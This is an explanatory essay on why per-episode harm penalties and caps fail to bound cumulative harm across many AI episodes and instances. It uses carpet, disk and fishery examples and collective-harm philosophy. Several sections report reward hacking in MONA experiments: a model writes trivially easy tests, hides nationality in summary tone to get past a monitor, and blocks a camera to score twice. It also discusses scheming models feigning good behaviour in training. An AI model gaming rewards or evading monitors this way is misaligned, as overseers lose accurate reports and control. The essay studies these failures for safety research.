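# Per-episode harm accounting and cumulative harm across many AI episodes and instances

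## What is an episode, and how is harm counted within one?

Per-episode harm accounting is a way to limit the damage an AI system does. Developers measure the harm in each episode, a bounded run of the system's activity, and either subtract it from the training score or cap it. Cumulative harm is the total across all episodes and all copies of the system. Harm too small to notice in one episode may be large after ten million, and a subtraction or cap that covers a single episode does not account for harm in the others. The subject draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own behaviour, and on the economics of shared resources.

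### The basic terms

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) defines an agent as anything that interacts with its surroundings and can usefully be described as pursuing a goal. By that definition, a working robot is an agent, but once its owner sends it for scrap it is just a piece of metal. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning has an example that illustrates most of the other terms, a mobile robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its charger. Reward is the number an agent receives for what it does, and learning means finding behaviour that raises the total. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and a reward of -3 each time its battery dies and someone has to rescue it.

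An episode is the bounded stretch of activity over which training adds up the reward. If it lasts T steps, the quantity to maximise is R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T. A game of chess and a trip through a maze are natural episodes. The can-collecting robot could go on indefinitely, but suppose its developers score each evening round as a separate episode. An instance is one running copy of the software, so if four hundred offices each run a copy, there are four hundred instances.

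Suppose also that the robot's wheels wear the carpet slightly on every round. Sutton and Barto remark that one might give such a robot negative reward for bumping into things. The developers could treat wear the same way and deduct a tenth of a point for every ten metres of carpet the robot crosses, which is a per-episode penalty. Or they could limit it to two hundred metres of carpet per round, which is a per-episode budget. Let R be the task reward in one episode and C the harm in it. With a penalty, training maximises R − λC, where λ is the penalty per unit of harm. With a budget, it maximises R subject to C ≤ d, where d is the cap.

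The carpet belongs to the landlord, who gets nothing from the cans. A harm that falls on someone other than the party whose action causes it is an externality. Korinek and Balwit's examples include a system that intrudes on people's privacy and one that keeps its users engaged by shutting them into echo chambers. They add that the aim is rarely to eliminate externalities, only to weigh them properly against the benefits. An office, likewise, may well accept some carpet wear for the sake of clean desks. The carpet is an awkward case because it is also a shared stock, a resource that carries over from one episode to the next and that many agents draw on. Visitors and every other robot on the floor wear it out too. Fish in a lake and the hours a volunteer has for answering messages are also shared stocks.

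### How developers put numbers on it

*Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (Vissa, Mane and colleagues, 2026) describes a small training project that used per-episode penalties. The project trained language models to do office chores in imitation versions of Jira, which tracks work tickets, and Confluence, a company wiki. In the task with the most complex scoring, the model has to create one ticket and one page. It earns 0.10 for each correct field, plus bonuses for checking before and after it writes. It loses 0.15 for each duplicate ticket or page, 0.15 for each call to a nonexistent tool, and 0.05 for each call beyond the sixth. The program then clips the total to between 0 and 1.

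Because the score is clipped at 1, a penalty in the formula doesn't always lower it. The positive amounts add up to 1.35, so an attempt that does everything right can lose 0.35 and still score 1. One duplicate ticket, together with the seventh call needed to file it, takes off 0.20 and leaves 1.15, which is still clipped to 1. On the published values, a model could therefore file one surplus ticket in every otherwise perfect attempt without lowering its score. Vissa and colleagues report that the trained model stopped making duplicates anyway, so the gap did no harm there.

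Harm can also be counted by multiplying helpfulness by a safety score. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that for GPT-5, OpenAI scored each answer to a safety-related prompt from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and used the product as the reward. An answer with a severe violation scores 0 for safety, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. A borderline answer that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety gets 0.4. The unit is a single answer, and its reward depends only on the prompt and that answer, so it is 0.4 whether the model gives such an answer once or a million times.

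A per-episode budget usually limits the average harm over many episodes, so it doesn't guarantee that every episode stays within the budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) uses simulated walking machines that should keep below a set speed. Each time step above that speed adds 1 to the episode's cost, and the expected cost per episode must stay within a budget of 25. A machine with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten has an average of 10. It satisfies the constraint, even though one episode in ten reaches four times the budget.

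### The carpet that is new every evening

In Sutton and Barto's definition, each episode ends in a reset, which matters more for cumulative harm than the sum of rewards does. The environment returns to a standard starting state, or to one drawn at random from a standard set, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. For the robot, this would mean starting each evening with a new carpet.

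Much of today's language model training works this way. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe the common pattern. The model attempts a task inside an environment, and a grader, which may be a program or another language model with a marking scheme, scores the attempt. The environment might be a code repository frozen at one version, or a working copy of Airbnb or Excel. A model can search the copy of Airbnb for the cheapest two-bedroom flat as often as training requires without sending a request to Airbnb's own servers.

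Developers take steps to isolate episodes from one another. In *ME-VLM* (2026), which trains a model for robots and software tools, each attempt starts from a saved snapshot in its own sandbox, an isolated working environment. The system then discards or resets the sandbox so that side effects cannot leak into other attempts. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) gives each episode a fresh private workspace with no network connection and fixed limits on running time and on how much the agent may write. Files in that workspace survive when the system wipes the model's message history partway through the task, but not after the episode ends. Vissa and colleagues restore their imitation Jira to its original state before they compute any reward, so the tracker never fills up.

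The environment is reset between attempts because the learning algorithm often compares several attempts at the same task, and the comparison is fair only if they start from the same state. Without resets, a mess left by one attempt could lower the score of the next, and training would then correct the wrong behaviour.

A reset does not cancel a penalty. Vissa and colleagues penalize a duplicate ticket, even though the reset will delete it, because they knew duplicates would be a nuisance in a real company. But the score misses any harm that nobody thought to include, and any harm that appears only after many episodes have left their traces in the same place. No single training episode contains a tracker with forty thousand duplicates, so no grader ever evaluates one.

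Deployment has no such reset. Tasks still begin and end, but each one starts from whatever the earlier ones left behind, and a duplicate ticket stays open until a person closes it. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) draws the same contrast for robots. Learning in the real world is continual, while the standard benchmarks assume that some mechanism, often a person in a laboratory, puts everything back so that the agent can try again. The paper is about whether robots can learn without such help, not about harm.

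### Two meanings of "episode"

So far an episode has been whatever the developers say it is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this definition can mislead. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour in training to gain power later, he distinguishes two meanings of "episode".

The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit of time that developers choose to call an episode, giving reward at its end, such as a game for a chess program or a conversation with a user for a chatbot. The incentivized episode, for a model acting at a given moment, is the stretch of time afterwards whose outcomes training actively punishes the model for failing to optimise. It cannot extend past the end of training, because training can adjust the model only in response to results that have already happened. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized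 episode cannot exceed six months, and it may be far shorter.

The two often coincide, partly because when the environment resets after each episode, what the model does in one has no obvious way to affect its reward in another. But developers cannot make them coincide just by choosing a label. Carlsmith imagines an agent that can each day either take 1 point for itself or hand 10 points to the next day's agent, with each day labelled an episode. If training pushes the agent to hand over the points, the incentivized episode is longer than a day, whatever the label. Carlsmith calls his understanding hazy, but he thinks some standard learning algorithms teach the agent to take its point, while others can sometimes teach it to hand over the points. Similarly, someone might call an ordinary language model's prediction of a single word an episode, but training also rewards the model for computation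 at one word that helps it predict later ones.

Selecting among whole models can also lengthen the horizon. If a developer trains a thousand agents on a hundred games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game, there is some pressure to sacrifice early games for the final one, even if each game is scored separately. Carlsmith expects this pressure to be weak in many cases compared with the direct adjustments made during training. It is still a reason to examine the training process and run experiments before assuming that the unit labeled an episode is the right one.

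The incentivized episode is the one that matters for harm. Suppose a chatbot's developers penalise harm within each conversation, and training really does stop at the end of the conversation. An effect that surfaces a week later then has no direct influence on what the model learns. A grader could try to predict that effect and mark the model down in advance. Carlsmith discusses training of this kind, in which people reward short-term behaviour that seems likely to lead to good long-term results. One weakness he identifies is that an evaluator may judge that a model's conduct will make a company successful in three years but be unable to tell whether it will also cause many harmful externalities, which would be visible to someone who could wait three years.

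### Why anyone wants short horizons

Safety researchers have proposed keeping the horizon short on purpose, because an agent that gains nothing after its episode ends has less reason to acquire money, influence or control that would outlast it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent that chooses actions only to raise the reward of the current episode. It runs in a sealed room with a human operator and cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode. By then it has received all the reward it will get for that episode, so power outside the room is of no use to it. Cohen and colleagues say the design is far too demanding to build. For systems that people can build, Carlsmith cautions that a short incentivized episode removes the direct pressure towards long-range goals, but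 a model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes might still end up with the goal of collecting gold coins for all time.

The same cut-off has a drawback. If nothing after the episode affects the agent's reward, the condition in which it leaves the carpet affects the reward only through any penalty the developers put on wear during the episode. Let C₁ be the harm in the first episode, C₂ the harm in the second, and so on, across all instances. Penalties and budgets apply to these numbers one at a time, or to their average, but the landlord has to replace the carpet when their sum gets too large. What does a limit on harm per episode imply about the total?

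## How can every episode stay within its limit while total harm keeps growing?

A limit on harm per episode limits the total only if the number of episodes is known. If no episode may do more than e units of harm, N episodes can do up to N × e. A limit of one dollar's loss per episode allows a loss of a thousand dollars over a thousand episodes and ten million dollars over ten million. If a budget of d limits only the average harm per episode, as with the walking machines, the expected total can reach N × d, and the actual total can be higher.

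The standard training objective doesn't include N, the number of times the finished system will run. As given in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026), it covers the T steps of a single run, and adding a penalty or a budget doesn't bring N in. A developer could multiply the objective by N, but the same behaviour maximises both R − λC and N × (R − λC), so the trained agent would be the same.

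*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a scheme for financial firms that counts harm this way. Each customer session is an episode, and the scheme records dollars lost, an index of exposed data and an index of compliance breaches as separate harms. Because their units can't be converted into one another, the bound applies to each harm separately. A firm could therefore keep its dollar losses trivial over a million sessions while its data exposure mounted up.

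### Over time, in parallel, across victims

A can-collecting robot that stays within its cap of 200 metres per round and works 250 evenings a year can cover up to 50 km of the same carpet. This harm is spread over time, which leaves some room for correction, since the landlord can see the worn path and complain before it becomes a hole.

Ten robots on the same floor can cover 2 km in one evening while each stays within its budget and has no record of the other nine. Harm from parallel instances can also happen too fast to be corrected. If a shared account has enough money for one more withdrawal and a thousand instances check the balance at noon, each will find enough for its own withdrawal.

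With one robot in each of four hundred offices, the total could reach 20,000 km a year, but no landlord bears more than 50 km of it. Harm spread over many victims is the hardest to notice because the total doesn't show up anywhere. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) imagines thousands of factories with chimneys so tall that nobody ever breathes in more than one molecule of poison from any one factory, yet many people fall ill. One factory's contribution to one victim may be too small to make any difference. The harm to each victim can also be small but noticeable, as in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021), which considers what people may do to stop those who would slightly harm each of a great many victims.

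### Four ways for harm to add up

Harm is additive when each unit adds the same amount to the total, however many came before. Wasted time is roughly like this. A per-episode penalty is adequate here, provided that λ reflects the full harm and applies to tiny amounts too. Total harm still grows with N, but total benefit grows faster because each episode's benefit exceeds its harm. A cap works less well because it allows any harm below the limit, whether or not the task was worth it. The most common mistake is probably rounding small harms to zero. If a grader ignores anything under a minute and an agent sends ten million messages that each waste 50 seconds, people lose about 139,000 hours and the grader records no harm.

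Other harms stay at zero until the accumulated side effects reach a threshold. Suppose an agent leaves a 5-megabyte log file in each episode on a shared disk with a million megabytes free. The first 200,000 files do no harm, but the next one doesn't fit, and every program that needs to write to the disk fails. A cap of 5 megabytes per episode is adequate if the agent will run 100,000 times, or if someone empties the disk now and then. Otherwise a smaller cap only postpones the failure. With a cap of 2.5 megabytes, it comes after 400,000 episodes. A penalty for observed damage works even less well, because it is zero for the first 200,000 episodes and then penalizes the next one for the whole breakdown, although that episode did the same as all the others.

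Compounding harm keeps growing after the episode that caused it has ended. If an agent spills one unit of weed seed a day and the weed spreads by 1% a day, the total after n days is ((1.01)ⁿ − 1)/0.01. That is about 3,680 units after a year, compared with 365 if the weed didn't spread. A limit on the daily spill misses about nine-tenths of the harm. Such a limit is adequate only if the weed dies back faster than it spreads. With a net loss of 1% a day, the total levels off at 100 units, but a thousand instances each spilling one unit a day would still bring it to 100,000.

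Small risks can also compound over many episodes. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses a point for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but runs through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher expected score per trip, about 89 points to 80, but the robot has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 such trips and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

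Their other example is a bet on a fair coin, in which a player stakes everything each round and either gains 50% or loses 40%. The average gain is 5% a round, so someone assessing each round separately would approve every one. But a win and a loss together leave the player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the money. A player who starts with 100 and wins half of 100 rounds ends with about 0.5. The average over all possible players is more than 13,000, because a very few of them get extremely lucky.

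Some cumulative harms have no formula. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the replies may make it harder for the person to consider any other explanation. The paper presents this as a scenario to investigate and does not claim that it happens in every system. If it does happen, adding up the scores of the replies would not measure the harm, which depends on the replies' repetition and order.

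### A lake and a fishing agent

The remaining kind of harm is damage to a stock that regenerates. What counts here is the rate of use, and a use that is harmless at one rate can be ruinous at three times that rate. Take a lake that can hold 1,000,000 kg of fish. If S is the stock in kilograms, the fish regrow each year by

0.4 × S × (1 − S/1,000,000).

The fish stock doesn't regrow when the lake is full, because there is no room, or when it is empty, because there are no fish left to breed. Regrowth is greatest at half capacity, at 0.4 × 500,000 × 0.5 = 100,000 kg. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on an energy reserve that refills by the same kind of rule, and traces the curve to Schaefer's 1954 work on fisheries.

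Now let developers train a fishing agent with a cap of 50 kg per trip, and assume that it always fills its quota, however thin the fish have become. At 1,000 trips a year it takes 50,000 kg. The stock falls from full until regrowth matches the catch, at about 854,000 kg, and stays there. At 3,000 trips the agent takes 150,000 kg a year, which is more than the lake can replace at any level of stock. Counting in yearly steps from a full lake, the figures run as follows, in thousands of kilograms:

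| Year | Stock at start | Regrowth | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 150 |
| 2 | 850 | 51 | 150 |
| 3 | 751 | 75 | 150 |
| 4 | 676 | 88 | 150 |
| 5 | 613 | 95 | 150 |
| 6 | 558 | 99 | 150 |
| 7 | 507 | 100 | 150 |
| 8 | 457 | 99 | 150 |
| 9 | 406 | 96 | 150 |
| 10 | 353 | 91 | 150 |
| 11 | 294 | 83 | 150 |
| 12 | 227 | 70 | 150 |
| 13 | 147 | 50 | 150 |
| 14 | 47 | 18 | 65 |

The lake runs out of fish in the fourteenth year, after about 1,300 of that year's trips. If fishing and regrowth are modeled as continuous instead of in yearly steps, the fish still run out in the fourteenth year, after 13.5 years. Until then, every trip catches 50 kg and stays within the limit. If training resets the lake before each episode, the agent only ever sees a full lake, from which a trip removes 0.005% of the fish.

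Regrowth rises every year until the seventh, so a biologist who measured only regrowth would think the lake was getting healthier. The lake could have sustained 2,000 trips from the start, but by the eighth year a cut to that number comes too late. The catch would be 100,000 kg and regrowth only 99,000 kg, and the gap would keep widening.

The safe cap per trip is 100,000 kg divided by the number of trips a year, which is 100 kg at 1,000 trips, 33 kg at 3,000 and 10 kg at 10,000. Even these caps leave little margin. With 3,000 trips at 33 kg, the stock settles at 550,000 kg, but it would start to collapse if an epidemic took it below 450,000 kg. With 10,000 trips at 10 kg, there is no margin.

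Nobody knows during training how many trips there will be, because that depends on how many people will later want fish and on who else fishes there. The developers could choose a 10 kg cap to be safe, but if there were only 1,000 trips, the village would get a tenth of the fish the lake could supply. The cap may also increase the number of trips. A customer who wants 150 kg needs three trips under a 50 kg cap and fifteen under a 10 kg cap, for the same amount of fish. A charge per kilogram that rose as the fish stock fell would respond to the total catch, but somebody would have to measure the stock first.

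### Hardin's pasture and Gordon's fishery

Economists have studied this problem since at least the 1950s. The best-known account is Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*, which describes a pasture open to everyone. Each herdsman gains by adding one more animal, so they all do, and together they ruin the pasture. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, had identified a different loss in fisheries. He argued that what people call depletion or overexploitation is really a sign that the sea yields no economic rent, meaning no surplus over the cost of catching the fish.

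Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, compares Hardin with Gordon and sides firmly with Gordon. In Karpoff's reading, Hardin, whose real subject was human population growth, blames individual freedom in a world of limited capacity and so favours coercion. Gordon and the economists who followed him blame the lack of exclusive rights. A fisher who holds back cannot keep others out, so new boats arrive as long as a trip covers its costs.

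The lake example shows the difference if the catch depends on the stock. Suppose a trip brings back 50 kg when the lake is full and proportionally less as the stock falls, and costs as much as 20 kg of fish sells for. Boats keep coming until a trip brings back only 20 kg, which happens at 4,800 trips a year with the stock at 400,000 kg. The lake doesn't collapse and keeps yielding 96,000 kg a year, close to its maximum, but the trips cost the value of 96,000 kg, so the fishers as a group gain nothing. A single owner would allow 2,400 trips, catch 84,000 kg, spend the value of 48,000 kg and keep the value of the other 36,000 kg. The 50 kg cap has no effect in either case, because no trip reaches it.

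So harm can build up without any physical exhaustion, and an inspector who checked only whether the stock was steady would miss it. Karpoff adds that two fishers racing each other to the best spot are enough to waste part of the lake's value. Collapse isn't inevitable, though. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite Elinor Ostrom's work, which found communities that sustain shared resources by monitoring total use, or at least one another's use, and applying graduated sanctions.

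### Does one trip matter?

Suppose the agent that always catches 50 kg, at 3,000 trips a year, skips its first trip. Everything after that happens one trip later, and the fish last just under three hours longer. Skipping a trip delays the collapse most when the lake is half empty, because the stock is then shrinking by only 50,000 kg a year and 50 kg lasts nearly nine hours. A grader who compared the world with and without a given trip would correctly find a delay of a few hours in a collapse up to 13 years away. But the effects of single trips do not add up to their combined effect. About 40,000 trips empty the lake, and 40,000 delays of nine hours total only about 41 years, whereas the fish could have lasted indefinitely at 1,000 trips a year.

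Philosophers have argued over cases like this since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, as Nefsky retells it in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, a thousand torturers each turn a dial by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference any one notch makes, but the thousand together cause agony. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. For a fishing agent, that would mean blaming each trip for the collapse. Nefsky asks what puts an act in the set if the harm would be the same without it. In *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) objected that there is no easy, practical way to get from the total effect of a set of acts to responsibility for any one of them. Parfit himself soon gave up the idea. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he wrote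 that he had been mistaken and that nobody ever needs to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

Kagan's solution doesn't rely on sets of acts. He thinks many of these cases hide a trigger. A butcher who buys chickens in crates of 25 reorders only after every twenty-fifth sale. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, which is an expected harm of one chicken. More generally, if n acts together do harm B, each carries an expected harm of B/n, and that can outweigh a small benefit. Kagan rejects the similar idea of assigning everyone 1/n of the blame, because a share of the total doesn't measure what one's own act changed. He concedes that if a difference is truly imperceptible and only perceptible harm counts, the expected harm is zero and the argument doesn't apply.

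Kagan puts overfishing among the trigger cases. Nefsky, in an earlier reply to him, doubted that there need be any exact fish whose removal ruins a population. The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) answers that only the word "healthy" is vague, and that around the blurred boundary each fish, or every few fish, makes the population's prospects a little worse. The model lake fits this answer at a steady 3,000 trips a year, since each trip brings the end of the fishery forward by some hours and none triggers it. But if the village is going to cut back to 2,000 trips a year at some point, the trip that takes the stock below 500,000 kg is a trigger, because the cutback can then no longer save the fishery. The dispute continues in Gunnemyr's *Making a vague difference* (2024), which finds serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument, as Nefsky did, but holds that she has not shown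 his conclusion to be false.

The reply in Budolfson's *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) is more awkward for anyone who wants to count expected harm against each episode. Budolfson imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, each purchase should therefore lead, on average, to about one more shirt. But anyone who knows the business knows that sales come nowhere near 18,001, which makes the expected number of extra shirts per purchase almost zero. So the expected effect of one act can differ from the average effect of all such acts.

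The same holds for the log files on the shared disk. If 50,000 episodes will run before someone empties the disk, the right charge for each file is practically zero. If about 200,000 will run and nobody can say exactly how many, the right charge is the chance that a given file is the first that doesn't fit, multiplied by the harm from the breakdown. The developer setting the charge therefore needs an estimate of N, the number of episodes that will run.

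## Does short-horizon training make an agent ignore the total?

The standard training objective leaves out the number of episodes and whatever happens after an episode ends, but this doesn't show that an agent trained on it won't care about cumulative harm. If training really does stop at the end of the episode, then it also doesn't correct the agent for causing later harm. Concluding that the agent is indifferent to that harm takes a separate argument, because training shapes what an agent does in the situations it meets and may leave much else about the agent undetermined.

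### A button that costs the next episode

The online essay *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a toy case in which an agent can press a button or not press it. Pressing gives the agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 points in the next.

Suppose training lasts 100 episodes, and pressing earns 1 point in the current episode but loses 10 in the next. An agent that always presses scores 1 in the first episode and −9 in each of the other 99, for a total of −890. An agent that never presses scores 0. Yet myopic training, which gives no credit or blame for consequences beyond a short horizon, teaches the agent to press. In any episode, pressing scores one point more than not pressing, either 1 against 0 if the agent didn't press in the previous episode or −9 against −10 if it did. The 10-point loss arrives in the following episode, where it lowers the score for both choices equally,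 so it doesn't affect which one training favors.

The essay treats pressing the button as the good result, because an agent that refuses the point gives up something now for more later, as does an AI that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims afterward. For cumulative harm, pressing is the bad result, since it does ten units of damage for one unit of benefit. Lengthening the horizon would stop the agent from pressing, but it would also bring back the patience that safety researchers wanted to remove.

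*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a drawback of algorithms that train an agent on a person's verdict on each action. A user can teach an agent to do a backflip this way without being able to do one, but has to work out which actions will lead to good results later. Ordinary reinforcement learning does this job, called credit assignment, automatically. The user is therefore responsible for avoiding long-term negative consequences, but this doesn't settle whether the agent would be indifferent to them.

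Short-horizon training can make very simple agents ignore the total. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting adds half a point to the current step's reward and subtracts one point from the next, so always defecting earns −0.5 a step and always cooperating earns 0. Plain learners that counted only the current step's reward almost never learned to cooperate. The agent's entire policy was one number, its probability of defecting, so the policy could not retain any concern about the next step.

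### What a language model brings with it

A language model has already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins. Carlsmith points out in *Scheming AIs* that reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded actions more likely but does not determine which goals the model ends up with. If gold coins are the only gold things in training, a model rewarded for collecting them may come to want gold things in general, and would then also go for gold cupcakes.

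By the same reasoning, a model that has read a lot about ruined fisheries might carry some concern for fish stocks into training. Whether training removes that concern depends on whether it ever lowers the reward. If the fishing agent trains only on full lakes, a reluctance to fish in a half-empty one never affects its behavior, so training doesn't remove it. If the reluctance makes the agent bring home 40 kg where 50 kg would score higher, training gradually removes it. The concern is therefore least likely to survive in a task like the button, where restraint lowers the reward a little every time.

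An agent doesn't have to look ahead to behave well, either. *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that an agent could have the short-sighted goal of not pressing the button, and so never press it while considering only the current episode. Similarly, an agent that habitually closes every ticket it opens will leave the tracker clean without thinking about forty thousand duplicates.

The essay also describes a stranger reason an agent might refrain. Suppose the agent wants only its own points but believes that the agent in the previous episode reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it can expect 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, it can expect 0. So it refrains, even though its choice can't change the past. This reasoning is called superrationality. In a second version, the button takes 10 points from every agent after the thousandth step. An agent that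 doesn't know which step it is at can expect to do better by refraining if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past the thousandth. Deployed models often face similar uncertainty, since an instance usually can't tell whether it is the tenth or the millionth to run.

Both arguments work only if the agent still follows them after training. An agent that refrains for either reason loses a point in every training episode where the button is available, so per-episode training tends to weaken both the restraint and the reasoning behind it.

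*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) offers indirect evidence on how language models regard their copies. Unmodified models judged an identical deployment to be themselves in fewer than 1% of responses. This suggests that models don't start with a sense of shared identity, but it doesn't rule out superrationality, which requires only that copies decide alike. In the same paper, variants trained to identify with something many copies share, such as their weights, did recognise a copy as themselves. They also came to favour there being more instances, which is undesirable when harm grows with the number of instances, though nothing in the training data expressed that preference.

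A direct test would give a model an ordinary task that does a little harm to outsiders, and mention in one version that a million copies are doing the same task. If the model behaved the same way in both versions, that would be evidence that it ignores the total harm. A harder test would be whether the model ever brought up the number of copies unprompted. Experiments in which several agents draw on one resource come closer to this, but their tasks already include the shared resource.

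### Longer horizons by accident

Training can also favor behavior that increases reward beyond the horizon its developers chose. Krueger and colleagues repeated their experiments with population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, randomly altering some of the copies' settings. Each learner still updated only on the current step's reward. But learners that had been cooperating with their future selves tended to score higher when they were compared, so they were copied more often, and large populations often learned to cooperate. This is consistent with Carlsmith's view that such selection is often weak, because the effect was strongest with large populations and frequent selection, in environments built to reveal it.

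Even without selection, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, again with a horizon of one step. The agent usually repeats its last action, so it mostly experiences defecting after defecting, which gives a reward of −0.5, and cooperating after cooperating, which gives 0. The algorithm credits the current action with a reward that resulted from the previous one, so it no longer estimates a higher value for defecting.

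An accidental long horizon protects a shared stock only if the damage lowers the agent's own reward, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma and with the button. The landlord pays for damage to the carpet, so an agent with a fifty-year horizon would have no more reason to spare it than an agent with a one-evening horizon.

A longer horizon can make things worse. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender scored on how well it predicted clicks. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of users faster and shifted their interests further. A recommender can improve its score by predicting its audience better or by ending up with a more predictable audience, and selection over longer periods rewards both.

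As a remedy, they tried context swapping, which moves learners around several copies of the environment so that each one inherits the results of another's actions. In the two simple tests, this brought behaviour close to that of the plain learners, with some exceptions, but it did not work well for the recommender. The remedy also has a drawback for cumulative harm, because an agent that will be in a different copy tomorrow loses its reason to conserve as well as its reason to invest.

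Krueger and colleagues add in a footnote that removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't prohibit the behaviour. A system with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them incidentally. Cumulative harm is often incidental too, as when the fishing agent empties the lake even though it gains nothing from the lake being empty.

### Supplying the foresight by approval

If a short horizon leaves later consequences to the user, one option is to include the user's judgement of them in the reward. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. It targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by means its designers would reject, and in particular hacks that take several steps to set up.

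Let r₁, r₂, … be the rewards for the agent's successive actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the first action on r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … up to the end of the episode, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An early action can therefore be reinforced for making a later hack possible. Myopic training uses r₁ alone. MONA uses r₁ + A₁, where A₁ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

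The overseer may be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, and gives the estimate without seeing what the action led to. Training then adjusts the agent on that one sum and moves on to the next action. The incentivized episode is a single step, which is shorter than what developers normally call an episode. Any foresight in the training signal comes from the overseer.

The method gives the right answer in the button example if the overseer knows about the delayed loss. Pressing then scores 1 − 10 = −9 and refraining scores 0, so the agent learns not to press, even though training never carries the later loss back to the earlier press. If the overseer doesn't know, pressing scores 1 and the agent learns to press.

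Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three small environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary training it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, and its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate ones.

In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, which always predicted the right decision in these invented data. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, so an English applicant got a more doubtful write-up than a Welsh one with identical finances. With MONA, changing the nationality did not change the decisions. The third experiment used a grid world where an agent could block a camera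 and score twice. The agent learned to do this with ordinary training but not with MONA.

The evidence is modest, since the two language-model tasks had only two steps each. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for the systems of their day. Heath (2026) checked the released data for the camera task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* and confirmed a hacking rate of 91.5% with ordinary training and 0.0% with MONA. He also replaced the exact approval with approval from a trained model. Hacking stayed at zero, but the best such agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. His training runs were a few thousand steps, against about a million in the original, so the agents may have needed more training.

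People also disagree about how short-sighted the resulting agent would be. In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, the podcaster Daniel Filan raised an objection that he attributed to the researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer judges an action by imagining where it leads, so an agent trained for approval has reason to plan for futures that look good to the overseer. For example, an AI writing a book might open with a paragraph that makes the overseer expect a bestseller, when the finished book would be propaganda for AI. If the objection is right, approval could teach an agent to consider long-run effects, including the total, but only as the overseer imagines them, mistakes included.

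### One overseer, many copies

That picture would have to include the other copies. An overseer who looks at one fishing trip can't tell whether it is one of 1,000 that year or one of 3,000. Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to produce approval. In the most cautious, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally, which gives them no particular reason to think of 2,999 other trips. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest prediction markets and whole research projects as sources of approval. A research team could at least be asked how many copies will run, although it would have to answer before anyone had deployed the agent.

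An overseer could improve the forecast by looking at what has happened to the lake, but basing approval on outcomes can be risky. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on playing each decision through to its outcome with a fixed model, the hidden use of nationality returned. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and they expect safety to fall as approval depends more on outcomes. Using last year's fish counts may be a milder case, because the overseer isn't scoring a trip by its own result. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments don't settle this, and deliberately feeding late harm back into training raises further problems.

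An overseer can do better by asking what would happen if every copy acted the same way. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) had language models play a game in which a player should be unpredictable. In one of the two roles, two copies of a model playing ideally would agree half the time. When the models reasoned before answering, copies given the same prompt agreed at least 83% of the time in that role, with one exception across all models and versions of the game. Approving an action for one instance is therefore nearly the same as approving it for every instance in the same situation.

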